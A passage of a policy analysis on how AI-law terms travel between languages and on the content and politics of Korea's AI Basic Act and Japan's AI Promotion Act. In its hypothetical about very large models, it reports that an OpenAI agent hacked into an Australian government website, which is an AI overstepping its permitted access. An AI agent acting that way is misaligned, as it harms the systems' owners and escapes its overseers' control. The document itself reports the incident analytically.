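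"Systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models, is easy to translate. Bank regulators already used the German *systemisches Risiko*, the French *risque systémique* and the Spanish *riesgo sistémico*. The definition is harder to translate because it lists both "safety" and "public security" among the things such a model might harm. German and Spanish use the same noun for both, so *die Sicherheit, die öffentliche Sicherheit* and *la seguridad, la seguridad pública* look like a repetition with an adjective added. The French version of the definition has *la sûreté, la sécurité publique*, but Article 1, on protecting "health, safety" and fundamental rights, translates "safety" as *sécurité*, so the same law uses two French words for one English word.

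The translations also differ slightly in grammar. The definition ends by saying that something can spread along the value chain, meaning all the businesses that build on a model. The Spanish verb is singular, so what spreads is the risk, while the German verb is plural and refers to the effects on the market.

A lawyer could base an argument on either difference, but it would probably fail, because a court would compare the versions and find that nobody meant *sûreté* to protect anything that "safety" doesn't. The Act also presumes that a model belongs in the strictest class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a threshold that is the same in every language. The translation hypothesis is therefore weak, at least for systemic risk.

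### From "high-risk" to "high-impact" in Korea

South Korean legislators changed a central term within their own language, which makes it easier to see whether the choice of word affects legal duties. In February 2023, a subcommittee of the National Assembly approved a draft AI law with special duties for AI in "high-risk areas" (*gowiheom*), a category much like the one the European Commission had proposed in 2021. The draft lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Members of the next Assembly introduced 19 bills, some of which again used "high-risk", and a committee merged them into the text that passed in December 2024. That text instead uses "high-impact AI" (*goyeonghyang*) for systems in listed areas such as health care and hiring.

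Companies had a reason to prefer the new word, since customers might shun a product that the law called high-risk. The science ministry did too, because it wanted the law to promote the industry as well as regulate it. Civic groups were asking for bans on some uses, as in the EU, and had nothing to gain from a softer label. Companies and the ministry are therefore the most likely supporters of the change, though their motives don't prove that they supported it. The term also had a foreign precedent, because the AI bill that the Canadian government introduced in June 2022 was about "high-impact systems".

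The definition changed less than the label. The 2023 draft already described high-risk AI as AI that might have a "significant impact" on life, physical safety and basic rights. The final Act covers systems that may significantly affect these or pose a danger (*wiheom*) to them, so the supposedly discarded word is still in the definition. The main duties are also broadly the same in both texts. Companies have to tell users about such AI, manage its risks and keep people supervising it. Both texts also let companies ask the ministry whether a system falls into the category.

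In some ways the law became stricter. The Act dropped the 2023 draft's principle of permitting new AI first and regulating it afterwards, which human rights bodies had criticised. It also includes a safety duty for models trained with very large amounts of computation. It is hard to find evidence in the text that the term "high-impact" made legislators less worried.

The Korean law's new term, "high-impact AI", corresponds to "high-risk AI" in the EU Act. But the EU Act also uses "high-impact capabilities" for those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so a reader who matches the English phrases will mistakenly compare Korean hiring software with the EU's frontier models.

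### "Super Intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US government would call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, in its documents. He urged other countries to do the same, according to ITmedia NEWS's *トランプ大統領、国連演説で「AI」を「Super Intelligence」に改称すると表明* (2026). A week later he signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026).

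Trump's order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence" (SI) covers their letters, websites, reports and policy papers, but not statutes. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines SI as whatever the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, so a spam filter counts as SI. Existing legal definitions stay as they are for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition.

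Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a machine that far surpasses people in nearly every field, and many of them fear such a machine most. Trump chose the word for AI in general because, in his view, "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". If his usage spread, people would take a warning about superintelligence as a warning about all AI, which would be much easier to dismiss.

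Japanese shows how this could happen. On 13 September AFPBB News, AFP's Japanese edition, reported growing concern about *chōchinō* ("superintelligence"), in the researchers' sense. Ten days later its *トランプ氏、AIを「超知能」に改称 地球温暖化になぞらえリスク一蹴* (2026) used the same word for Trump's new name for AI, adding the English pronunciation and "SI" in brackets. ITmedia avoided the clash by leaving "Super Intelligence" in English. 人民網日本語版's *AIの呼称について外交部報道官が記者の質問に回答* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily, spelled it out in katakana. In Korean, 문's *미·중 "AI 대신 '슈퍼지능(SI)' 용어 사용…국제 수로 통행료 부과 안 돼"* (2026) used *syupeo jineung*, half English and half Korean, which readers can tell apart from the established *chojineung*.

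Chinese media could not avoid the confusion in the same way, because *chaoji zhineng* was already the word for superintelligence. *美国为何给人工智能改名？* ("Why is the US renaming AI?", 2026), a commentary in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, explains the term's academic meaning and adds that today's models do not meet it. This is a reasonable way to prevent confusion, but it only helps people who read the commentary.

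Most governments kept the term "AI". South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said "SI" while describing American plans to the National Assembly, and his ministry then had to deny that Korea would follow the US in replacing "AI". *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI* (Lee, 2026) quotes an official saying there had been "no consideration at our level". But Bae also cited the American push as one reason for a new state-backed project to build a frontier model.

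Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament on 8 October that AI should keep its name for now. One practical reason to keep it is that "SI" already stands for systems integration, a large part of the IT business, in Japan and Korea, and is a common abbreviation for *système d'information* in France. France and Germany were in any case bound by the AI Act, whose terms, *intelligence artificielle* and *künstliche Intelligenz*, only EU legislators can change.

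Even the US federal government did not switch terms completely. Giella found in December that its agencies were still using both, and California's governor had ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

China gave the most careful reply to the American term "super intelligence". After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the White House announced that the two had agreed to use the term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The American fact sheet lists an "SI Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese list of outcomes has the same two items, but 香港中通社's *中國外交部：尊重美方"超級智能"提法* (2026) shows that both use *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for AI. When reporters asked about the American term, the foreign ministry replied that China "respects" the US wording and that the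 parties could discuss the matter further. The full answer, in 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), contains no promise to use the term, so each government could describe the same agreement to its own public in its own words.

### What gets across a language border

Most readers saw news reports about the two documents, not the documents themselves. Such reports usually reach another language through an agency such as AFP, Reuters or Japan's Kyodo, which sells its stories to other outlets. Editors at those outlets pick some stories, cut them, write new headlines and add local background. They often work from a translation that someone else has already shortened, which is called relay translation. A qualification can be dropped at any stage, and later editors and translators can't restore it without checking the original.

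Takaichi gave practical reasons in her answer to Yuichiro Tamaki, an opposition leader. She said that "AI" is the standard term in government documents and academic papers, that replacing it everywhere at once would be hard, and that Japan would watch what other countries did. Kyodo reported her answer, and several Chinese outlets carried the story within a day.

| Chinese headline, 9 October 2026 | Meaning |
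|---|---|
| 高市反对将AI更名为"超级智能" | Takaichi opposes renaming AI "Super Intelligence" |
| 是AI是SI，高市早苗跟特朗普"唱反调" | AI or SI, Takaichi strikes a discordant note with Trump |
| 高市早苗公开反对特朗普 | Takaichi publicly opposes Trump |

The first comes from 津云新闻's *高市反对将AI更名为"超级智能"* (2026), the second from 经济日报's *是AI是SI，高市早苗跟特朗普"唱反调"* (2026) and the third from 观察者网's *高市早苗公开反对特朗普* (2026). All three headlines omit her "for now", and the third also omits AI. The third article ends with a post by Trump, also dated 8 October, calling anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY". Given the time difference, Takaichi had probably answered before Trump posted, but putting the two statements together makes them look like a quarrel. A fourth item, 界面新闻's *高市早苗表态不改用"SI"，称"AI"称呼已成为主流* (2026), reached readers of the Chinese portal Sina through several intermediaries: the newspaper Reference News cited Kyodo,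 界面新闻 cited Reference News in a Weibo post, and another account copied that post to Sina.

All four got the facts right, but their editors chose to focus on a conflict between two famous people, and they were unlikely to pick a definition over that. China's state broadcaster CCTV gave a sober account of the American order in *特朗普签署行政令 美官方将"人工智能"改称为"超级智能"* (张, 2026), even noting that agencies need not alter old contracts. But it left out the clause defining SI as the same thing as AI, and without that clause the order looks like an official finding that superintelligence has arrived.

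Headlines can also change who a statement is attributed to. 문's article attributes the agreement on the new term to the White House, but its headline presents it as a joint statement by the United States and China. A Korean who read only the headline would think Beijing had accepted the term. Headlines can alter meaning without translation, too. The White House said the new channel was for "SI incidents", but the CBS News headline, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, uses "AI safety" instead.

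Translated coverage sometimes gets facts wrong too. On 26 July 2026 a digest account on Sina published 每日新闻摘录's *韩国实施全球首部《AI基本法》* (2026), which reports that Korea's AI Basic Act took full effect on 22 July. The Act had been in force since 22 January; perhaps somebody misread a 1 as a 7 and took an old story for a new one. The item is only a few hundred Chinese characters long, but throughout it calls the regulated category *gao fengxian* ("high-risk"), a term Korean legislators had deliberately dropped.

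### Do readers work it out from context?

The main objection to the translation hypothesis is that people hardly ever read a word alone. China has a Work Safety Law and a National Security Law, both with *anquan* in the title, and readers understand that one covers workplaces and the other state security. German speakers make the meaning clear with compounds such as *Arbeitssicherheit* (safety at work) and *Cybersicherheit* (cybersecurity). The objection looks strong for official texts. Korea kept its duties when their label changed, EU judges have a method for handling language versions that diverge, and neither Korea nor Japan adopted the American term.

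Context helps less when a phrase is new and has two possible meanings. A Chinese document on *rengong zhineng anquan* (AI safety or AI security) could be about a model that nobody can stop, a data leak or forbidden political content, and the reader can't tell which from the title. Slogans, headlines and the names of institutes come with little context, and relay translation, which goes through an intermediate language, removes more of it.

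A law with the same duties also does not prove that the public understood it in the same way. Researchers could test this by giving Korean readers the same article, using either *gowiheom* (high-risk) or *goyeonghyang* (high-impact), and asking who should be responsible and what the government should do. Kahneman and Tversky's result gives reason to expect some difference. But a Korean official can consult the whole Act, whereas someone who read the Sina item in July got the wrong date and category, with nothing in the text to correct either.

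## Which risks does Korea's AI Basic Act regulate, and why?

Korea's AI Basic Act has more articles on helping the AI industry than on regulating it. Of the 46 articles in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's table of contents (2026), 17 are in a chapter on matters such as training data, start-ups and data centres, and only six place duties on companies. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), an overview for the Stimson Center in Washington, reports that lawmakers often say 80 to 90 percent of the Act promotes industry. That figure is correct only if every article that doesn't impose a duty counts as promotion, including the definitions.

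The Act's stated purpose is also mixed. It aims to protect human rights and dignity and improve the quality of life "while strengthening national competitiveness", in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) describes the Act as a mixture of a European model that stresses rights and an American one that stresses industry, leaning towards industry.

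The duties themselves cover openness about the use of AI, AI in sensitive areas, and very large models.

### Five years of bills

Members of the National Assembly began introducing AI bills in 2020, according to the law firm Hwawoo's *AI 컴플라이언스와 거버넌스* (2024). The government published an AI strategy in December 2019 and a roadmap for AI legislation a year later. The plan to legislate therefore predates both ChatGPT and the sexual deepfake scandal of 2024, though the scandal may have sped up the Act's passage or changed a clause.

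The Act merges 19 bills, of which twelve came from the opposition, five from the ruling party and two from both (Shin & Kim, *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과*, 2024). The Assembly's science committee unanimously approved the merged text on 26 November 2024, and the judiciary committee approved it on 17 December (Yulchon, *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Between those votes, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. The full Assembly still passed the bill on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions (ZDNet Korea, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수*, 2026).

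That margin, in that month, suggests that the text contained little that either side wanted to contest. The votes are also weak evidence of members' motives, because a member who wanted more data centres and one who worried about biased hiring software could both vote yes.

The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the detail is in other documents. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists them in order of rank below the Act: an enforcement decree, ministerial notices and non-binding guidelines. The science ministry missed its own June deadline for a draft decree and first released one on 8 September 2025. Public comment on a revised draft ran from 12 November to 22 December. Two days later the ministry announced that it would keep the draft largely unchanged (Yoo, 2025), which left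 companies about four weeks to prepare. The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December, before it took effect.

### Labels and notices

The transparency rules apply to the most companies. Anyone who offers a product based on generative AI or high-impact AI must tell users so in advance, for instance in the terms of service or on the screen. The company must also label generative AI output. For ordinary output, a watermark that only software can read is enough if the user also gets one readable notice. Deepfakes, meaning artificial sounds, images or videos that are hard to tell from reality, need a label that people can recognise. According to Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the guidelines require a wholly generated video to show a logo from beginning to end but allow a work of art to carry something less obtrusive. Companies can skip the notice where the use of AI is obvious.

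These rules address deception. A label can stop a viewer from believing a false video of a politician, and it might make voice fraud harder. It does much less for a girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her, because the picture humiliates her with or without a watermark. The duty to label also falls on the company that provides the service. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) notes that the Act does not regulate users, so the classmate who made the picture has no duty under it, though he may have committed a crime under another law.

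Lee gives the example of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which could turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones in January 2026, the month the Act took effect. Lee concludes that the Act would have required only a watermark, with a small fine if xAI left it out. According to Shin & Kim, the ministry would have had to order xAI to add the watermark before it could impose the fine.

### Ten sensitive areas

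Legislators replaced "high-risk" with "high-impact" but still defined the category by a list of ten areas, to which the government can add others by decree. Six are mainly about physical safety: energy supply, drinking water, health care services, medical devices, nuclear facilities and transport. The other four involve decisions about individuals: the use of biometric data such as faces and fingerprints in criminal investigations, judgements such as hiring and lending, public bodies' decisions about services and charges, and the assessment of pupils from nursery to secondary school.

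The list does not separate near-term harm from catastrophic risk. The Act puts discrimination in hiring, a near-term harm, under the same heading as a failure at a nuclear plant or in the energy supply, which could be catastrophic in the sense of bringing down a vital system.

A company has to check before launch whether its system is high-impact. If it is unsure it can ask the ministry, which normally has 30 days to answer and can take another 30. Developers and deployers (companies that use somebody else's AI to serve customers) then share five duties:

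- They plan how to find and reduce risks to life, safety and basic rights.
- They explain results as far as is technically possible, including the main criteria and an overview of the training data.
- They protect users, for example through testing, complaint channels and privacy measures.
- They put people in charge who can step in.
- They keep records of all this for five years.

The company publishes the main points on its website, with the name and contact details of the person supervising the system. In many cases the developer builds a safeguard and the deployer operates it. For example, the developer designs an emergency stop, and the deployer must be able to use it. Companies should also "make efforts" to assess the effect on basic rights (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). Public bodies give priority to assessed products, which gives companies a commercial incentive to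 do the assessment.

All of this depends on how many systems count as high-impact, and the guidelines have kept that number very low. A system must be used in a listed area and be able to significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. In many sectors, it generally does not qualify if a person with proper authority makes the final decision after actually reviewing its output, rather than approving everything. Medical devices follow a separate classification. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the government said when the Act took effect that no domestic service was yet high-impact, though fully self-driving vehicles might be one day.

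The part of the Act most concerned with discrimination and accidents names hiring and loans, yet it applied to no Korean service when it took effect. This result depends largely on ministry guidelines rather than the text legislators passed. The ministry can rewrite these guidelines, and no court has to follow them.

### Models above 10²⁶ operations

The third set of duties applies only to a model that took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train (ten times the EU's threshold), uses state-of-the-art technology, and could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. The ministry considered American practice when it set the compute threshold. The threshold is a total for the whole of training, although several English descriptions, including Lee's and the ministry's translated press release, give it as operations per second, which is a measure of computer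 speed.

Developers of such models have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and prepare for accidents. Eichen takes most of the practical detail from the ministry's supporting documents. A team independent of development, business and marketing assesses the risks, and the company updates its record of them every quarter. Developers look for misuse, bias, security weaknesses and "systemic risks", partly by having testers attack the model (red-teaming). They submit their documentation to the ministry within three months of establishing that the model qualifies.

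The clearest Korean reference to loss of control is in the rules on incidents. They list it as an example of a safety incident, in the same item as major malfunctions and alongside illegal output and leaks of personal information. A developer must report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its first response within seven days and explain how it resolved the matter within 15 days. But the Korean rules do not bar a company from training a model that it might be unable to control.

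Few models come anywhere near 10²⁶ operations, and Korean ones probably fall well short. The companies most likely to have these duties are American.

### A hiring tool and a large model

Suppose a company in Seoul sells software that scores job applicants. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-impact areas, so whether the software counts as high-impact depends on how much it decides. It probably does if it automatically rejects the bottom half of applicants, but probably doesn't if a manager who can overrule it reads every application properly.

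Under the guidelines, a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system, such as hiring software that rejects applicants automatically, counts as both a developer and a deployer, so it takes on both sets of duties. It has to look for groups of applicants that the software might treat unfairly, explain the software's main criteria and keep the ability to pause it. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses sex discrimination against job seekers as its example of what an impact assessment might find. But companies need only make an effort to carry out the assessment, and the Act doesn't specify how much bias is too much.

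Shin & Kim define a user as someone who receives an AI product or service, which describes an employer who buys hiring software better than it describes a rejected applicant. If the employer is the user, the "user protection" duty mostly protects the employer, and an employer that only buys the tool for its own hiring probably has no duties under the Act.

Now suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. How customers use it matters much less here, because the duties depend mainly on the model's size and abilities. If the model meets the other two conditions, the company has to run the risk programme and file the documents even if nobody ever uses the model for hiring.

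If an agent running on this model hacked into a Korean government website, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the ministry. OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell the Australian agency. The Korean deadline might not have applied to that agent, because OpenAI was running it internally and the Act defines a developer as someone who develops *and provides* AI.

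The two cases can also overlap. Someone who substantially modifies a large model may take over its developer's safety duties, and the guidelines list connecting the model to a high-impact system as one example of such a change. A small company that sells hiring software could therefore, at least on paper, become subject to rules written for the world's biggest AI developers. The ministry presumably would not enforce the rules this way, but a start-up's lawyer can't advise a client on that assumption.

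### What can the ministry do to a company?

The highest fine under Korea's act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million, and more for very large companies. For most breaches of the Korean act, the ministry first orders the company to fix the problem and can fine it only if it ignores the order.

| Duty | Harm it addresses | First sanction |
|---|---|---|
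| Tell users in advance that a product uses AI | Deception about dealing with a machine | Fine |
| Label generated content, and deepfakes visibly | Deception by fakes, including fraud and disinformation | Corrective order |
| Five duties for high-impact AI | Accidents, discrimination, wrong decisions | Corrective order |
| Assess effects on basic rights | Discrimination and other violations of rights | None |
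| Manage risks and report incidents for very large models | Misuse, serious malfunction, loss of control | Corrective order |
| Appoint a representative in Korea | None directly; it gives the ministry someone to deal with | Fine |

The last duty applies to foreign companies without an office in Korea if they have at least a trillion won in total annual revenue, ten billion won in AI revenue, or a million Korean users a day. The US International Trade Administration advises American AI, cloud and software companies to check whether the duty covers them.

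Companies have little reason to fear the fine yet, because the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, until January 2027 or later. During that time it investigates only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or violations of human rights. Lawyers disagree about whether it can still issue corrective orders. Eichen thinks it can, while Shin & Kim say those orders are also on hold.

The Act does not cover AI used solely for national defence or national security, and neither does the EU's. The ministry must apply the Act to a faulty exam-marking program, but not to a faulty program that picks military targets.

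### "Effectively unregulated" or "detrimental to competitiveness"?

Lee (2025) reported both of these verdicts on the draft decree in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, for the business newspaper Hankyung. Both complaints can be correct, since a vague law costs a small company money for lawyers whether or not it protects anybody, so criticism from both directions doesn't show that the ministry found a sensible middle.

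Start-ups complained mostly that the Act was vague and gave them too little time to prepare. In December 2025 the industry group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups, and 98 percent did not feel ready to comply. The group had an interest in that result, and people often feel unready for a law whose decree is still a draft. Still, the complaint was fair, because the ministry settled the decree only that month. Companies also objected that a firm of five people has the same duties as Samsung. At least one lawmaker proposed postponing the Act until January 2029. ITIF, a Washington think tank that usually favours light regulation, praised Korea in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) for combining a strategy, an industrial policy and regulation in one statute, but called the Act's regulatory mandates "blunt".

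The ministry refused to suspend the duties but did suspend the fines. It also opened a help desk, promised money towards certification and impact assessments, and agreed that companies complying with a similar rule in another law, such as the one on digital medical products, would count as complying with this one. ZDNet Korea reported on 31 March that weekly consultations at the help desk had dropped to a third of their earlier level. Companies may have understood the rules by then, or stopped worrying about them. The rules remained vague, however, and Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) found industry still asking in July how to tell what is high-impact.

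Civil society groups objected that the thresholds cover too little, that the grace period removes the consequences, and that the Act does nothing for people harmed by AI they do not use. Human rights lawyers pointed to impersonation and fraud as harms that labelling does not repair. Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree was too unclear and would probably leave gaps and loopholes, according to Lee's overview for the Stimson Center. Start-ups also complained that it was vague, but unlike the commission, they feared that it would cover too many systems. In January the government said that no domestic service was high-impact, which suggests that the commission was closer to the truth.

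These critics got much less from the ministry. It answered that regulation should stay at the necessary minimum and that guidelines would fill in the details. It had consulted civic groups on the decree but made no major changes after the public comments. Civil society's position improved somewhat in March 2026, when the ministry set up a 50-member group to study reforms of the Act, with one section each for civil society, industry and legal scholars. A smaller group began drafting clauses in September. Where the sections disagree sharply, it may write two versions of a clause and leave the choice to others.

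### A top-three AI power

The ministry announced that in drafting the decree it had "focused on promoting rather than regulating", with the growth of the domestic industry in mind. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the decree an "institutional cornerstone" for Korea's position among the world's top three AI powers. These statements are fairly direct evidence that an industrial aim shaped the decree, since they come from the people who wrote it. They are weaker evidence about the Act, which the Assembly had passed under a different president and science minister.

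The plans that the Act calls for have the same aim. The Act requires the science minister to draw up a basic AI plan every three years. The current plan, the *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026) of the presidential AI strategy committee and the science ministry, covers 2026 to 2028 and sets out a vision of Korea as one of the top three countries in AI. Its twelve strategy areas, none of which has safety in its name, include computing infrastructure, "securing AI models", regulatory reform and a defence sector strengthened by AI.

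"Securing AI models" here means having domestic models. In August 2025 the ministry chose five Korean teams, including LG and SK Telecom, to build national foundation models with public support. The Act does not mention a national champion, but its articles on training data, data centres and research institutes provide much of what such a project needs. Its safety duties are unlikely to hinder the project, because they would apply to a Korean model only once it reached 10²⁶ operations. Protecting these teams may have been one reason for setting the threshold so high, but the ministry cited foreign rules and the pace of technical progress and did not mention the Korean models.

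The budget gives a rougher picture of the priorities. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports the figures for 2027, which Lee Ju-hee, a member of the governing Democratic Party, obtained. The ministry plans to spend 6.149 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1. One project to buy servers with AI chips costs 140 times the whole safety budget. Buying chips costs more than hiring safety researchers, so a large gap doesn't prove neglect. It is harder to explain the ratio's rise from 36 to 1 in 2024 that way. Safety spending will grow by 36 percent in 2027, but spending on performance and infrastructure will more than double.

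This resembles the "atoms for development" that Jasanoff and Kim found in Korean nuclear policy, but the resemblance explains little. Other countries also want to lead in AI, and the Action Plan cites American and Chinese plans of July 2025 as part of its background. "Atoms for development" may help explain why Korea attached such small penalties when it adopted the EU's idea of a list, but it can't explain why Korea has a list at all.

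### Security after Mythos

*국가 안보가 된 AI, 통제와 혁신의 기로에 서다* ("AI has become national security and stands at a crossroads between control and innovation"), a column in the technology newspaper Electronic Times (최, 2026), describes a new reason for Koreans to worry about AI. Two models from the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, became unavailable on 12 June 2026, 72 hours after their release. The US Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using them on national security grounds, and the column attributes the ban to Mythos's formidable ability to carry out cyberattacks.

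For a Korean reader, this story raised two dangers. Somebody could use such a model against Korea, and Washington could cut Korea off from the world's best AI within days. The first calls for better defences and the second for sovereign AI. A single column can't show which worried the country more. Official plans from the following months addressed both but didn't name Mythos as the reason. In September the strategy committee announced that security would become a basic principle at every stage from developing a model to running it, according to 박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*. The committee also promised military AI models, a Korean framework for AI cybersecurity, and support for a separate law on AI in defence.

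Members of the Assembly were quicker, introducing nine bills to amend the Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August. The table lists eight of them, from 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

| Main sponsor | Date | What the bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | 25 June | Make companies set limits on an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of linking it to other systems |
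| Lee Hoon-ki, Democratic Party | 26 June | Establish that companies may train AI on data that isn't personal |
| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | 8 July | Exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling |
| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | 21 July | Require security reviews and access controls when public bodies use AI |
| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | 26 July | Make developers add machine-readable labels and deployers add visible ones |
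| Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | 3 August | Let the state designate and manage models that could gravely endanger national security or public safety |
| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | – | Treat AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact |
| – | – | Count children and teenagers among the groups vulnerable to AI |

Kim Sung-won's bill is the biggest departure from the Act. His office argued that powerful new models had made threats to national security real, and that the current law has only general rules for high-impact AI. This leaves out the Act's duties for very large models, but the bill would still add to them. Developers now assess their own models and send the results to the ministry, whereas under the bill the state would decide which models are dangerous. The bill also calls these models "high-risk", bringing back a word that legislators removed in 2024, when it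 referred to a different kind of AI.

All nine bills came after 12 June, so they could be a reaction to Mythos. The bill on agents can't have been a response to the Medicare break-in, which became public only in September. But several of the bills have nothing to do with security. Three would ease or clarify the rules for companies, and Jeon's would fill a gap in the list, which covers hiring but doesn't mention employers' use of software on existing staff. Four of the seven named sponsors had also sponsored one of the 19 original bills, so some of the proposals were probably left over from 2024. By 7 August none of the nine had got beyond public notice or referral to the science committee.

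The amendments that did take effect that summer were those the Assembly had passed on 30 December. Most of their new rules started on 21 July, which may be why a Chinese digest account dated the whole Act to July. The amendments are almost entirely about promoting AI. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), public bodies must give priority to AI products in their purchasing, a state-backed venture fund can invest in AI start-ups, and universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with government support.

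The amendments also protect "AI-vulnerable groups" by helping them pay for AI. In the accompanying decree, these groups include disabled people, people over 65, job seekers, farmers, women returning to work after a break and employees of small companies outside the Seoul region. All of them may find AI hard to use or afford. A job seeker counts as vulnerable because she can't afford a good chatbot, not because a program might reject her application. This shifts the framing of the problem from the harm AI does to people to the harm of going without it.

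Another amendment followed in the autumn. It obliges publicly funded projects to share their training data through AI Hub, a government platform, according to Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (13 October 2026).

### New laws only after harm

By then the Assembly was producing AI bills faster than ministries could keep them consistent. Members introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in the 29 months to 19 October 2026, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). These figures measure attention to AI. Many of the bills are mainly about something else, and most will never become law.

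On 6 November the strategy committee adopted a framework that requires all ministries to consider amending the Basic Act or another existing law before they write a new one. The main exception is defence and national security, which the Basic Act doesn't cover. Data centres may also get their own law if industry needs one quickly. The government would rather clarify existing rules for companies than add duties. Ha Jung-woo, who runs the committee day to day, said the aim was consistent legislation, so that companies could plan ahead and the public could feel safe, as Electronic Times' *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* (2026) reported.

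The framework allows for fast new legislation against the misuse of AI only if a danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights has become real and existing law cannot deal with it. This comes close to making it official policy to wait for a focusing event before legislating. That approach suits deepfakes and fraud, where each case is terrible for the victim but lawmakers can still prevent the next one, but not catastrophic risk, where the law is needed before the danger becomes real.

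At the same meeting, the committee partly addressed this by creating seven task forces, including one on cyber resilience and one on a national response to superintelligence. The cyber group has until March 2027 to design a way to check the security of AI systems and at least three scenarios for failure and recovery at AI data centres. The superintelligence group reports directly to Ha and has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the Action Plan. The group's name uses the established word for superintelligence, *chojineung*, rather than *syupeo jineung*.

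"Response" could mean preparing to control such a machine or to profit from it, and the committee has not specified which kinds of proposal it expects. The task force for a Korean AI industry has much more specific orders. It must test at least ten combinations of Korean models and Korean AI chips, build three services with them and deploy those services at five or more sites.

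## Why did Japan pass an AI law without penalties?

Korea has suspended its fines for AI companies, but Japan's AI Promotion Act never had any. The Diet passed the act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. In November 2026, the government outlined an amendment that would add penalties.

### What the Act asks for

The AI Promotion Act (2025) is meant to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy. Under its basic principles, Japan should keep its own ability to develop AI and make its AI industry more competitive. Harm first comes up in the fourth paragraph of Article 3, which states that developing or using AI for wrongful purposes or by improper methods may encourage crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to citizens. The paragraph calls for transparency and "other necessary measures" in response.

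In this frame, the blame falls on people who misuse AI, and there is little about systems that do something nobody intended. *Anzen* (safety) appears in the Act only as part of the term for national security, and the article on guidelines is headed "Ensuring Appropriateness".

Most of the law's duties fall on the state, which must support research, share computing facilities and data, train people, write guidelines that follow international norms and draw up a basic plan. The prime minister chairs a new AI headquarters to which every minister belongs. Under Article 7, companies should try to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with government measures. Under the law, citizens should also try to take more interest in AI.

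Article 16, the provision closest to regulation, requires the government to analyse cases in which misuse of AI violated people's rights, and then to guide and advise companies. The government cannot use it to demand documents, stop a product or impose a fine. A company that refuses to cooperate breaches Article 7 but faces no penalty under the Act. If the Seoul company that sells hiring software moved to Tokyo, the Act would not require it to explain a rejection or keep records, though Japanese labour and privacy law would still apply.

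### Fourteen risks and the laws that cover them

*中間とりまとめ* ("Interim Report", 2025) sets out the reasoning for a law without penalties. The government's AI Strategy Council and a study group on AI legislation completed it on 4 February 2025, after consulting 15 researchers, companies and public bodies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. Its introduction first covers fraud using fake websites and synthetic voices, then manipulation with false information, then cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

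A table in the interim report matches 14 risks with existing laws. The order is roughly from a company's everyday legal worries to the exotic:

1. Typing trade secrets into an AI service
2. Copyright infringement
3. Infringement of designs and trademarks
4. Violations of privacy
5. Malfunctioning products, such as self-driving cars
6. Deepfakes
7. Bias
8. Manipulation through disinformation
9. Wrong decisions by public bodies
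10. Cyberattacks
11. Hallucination
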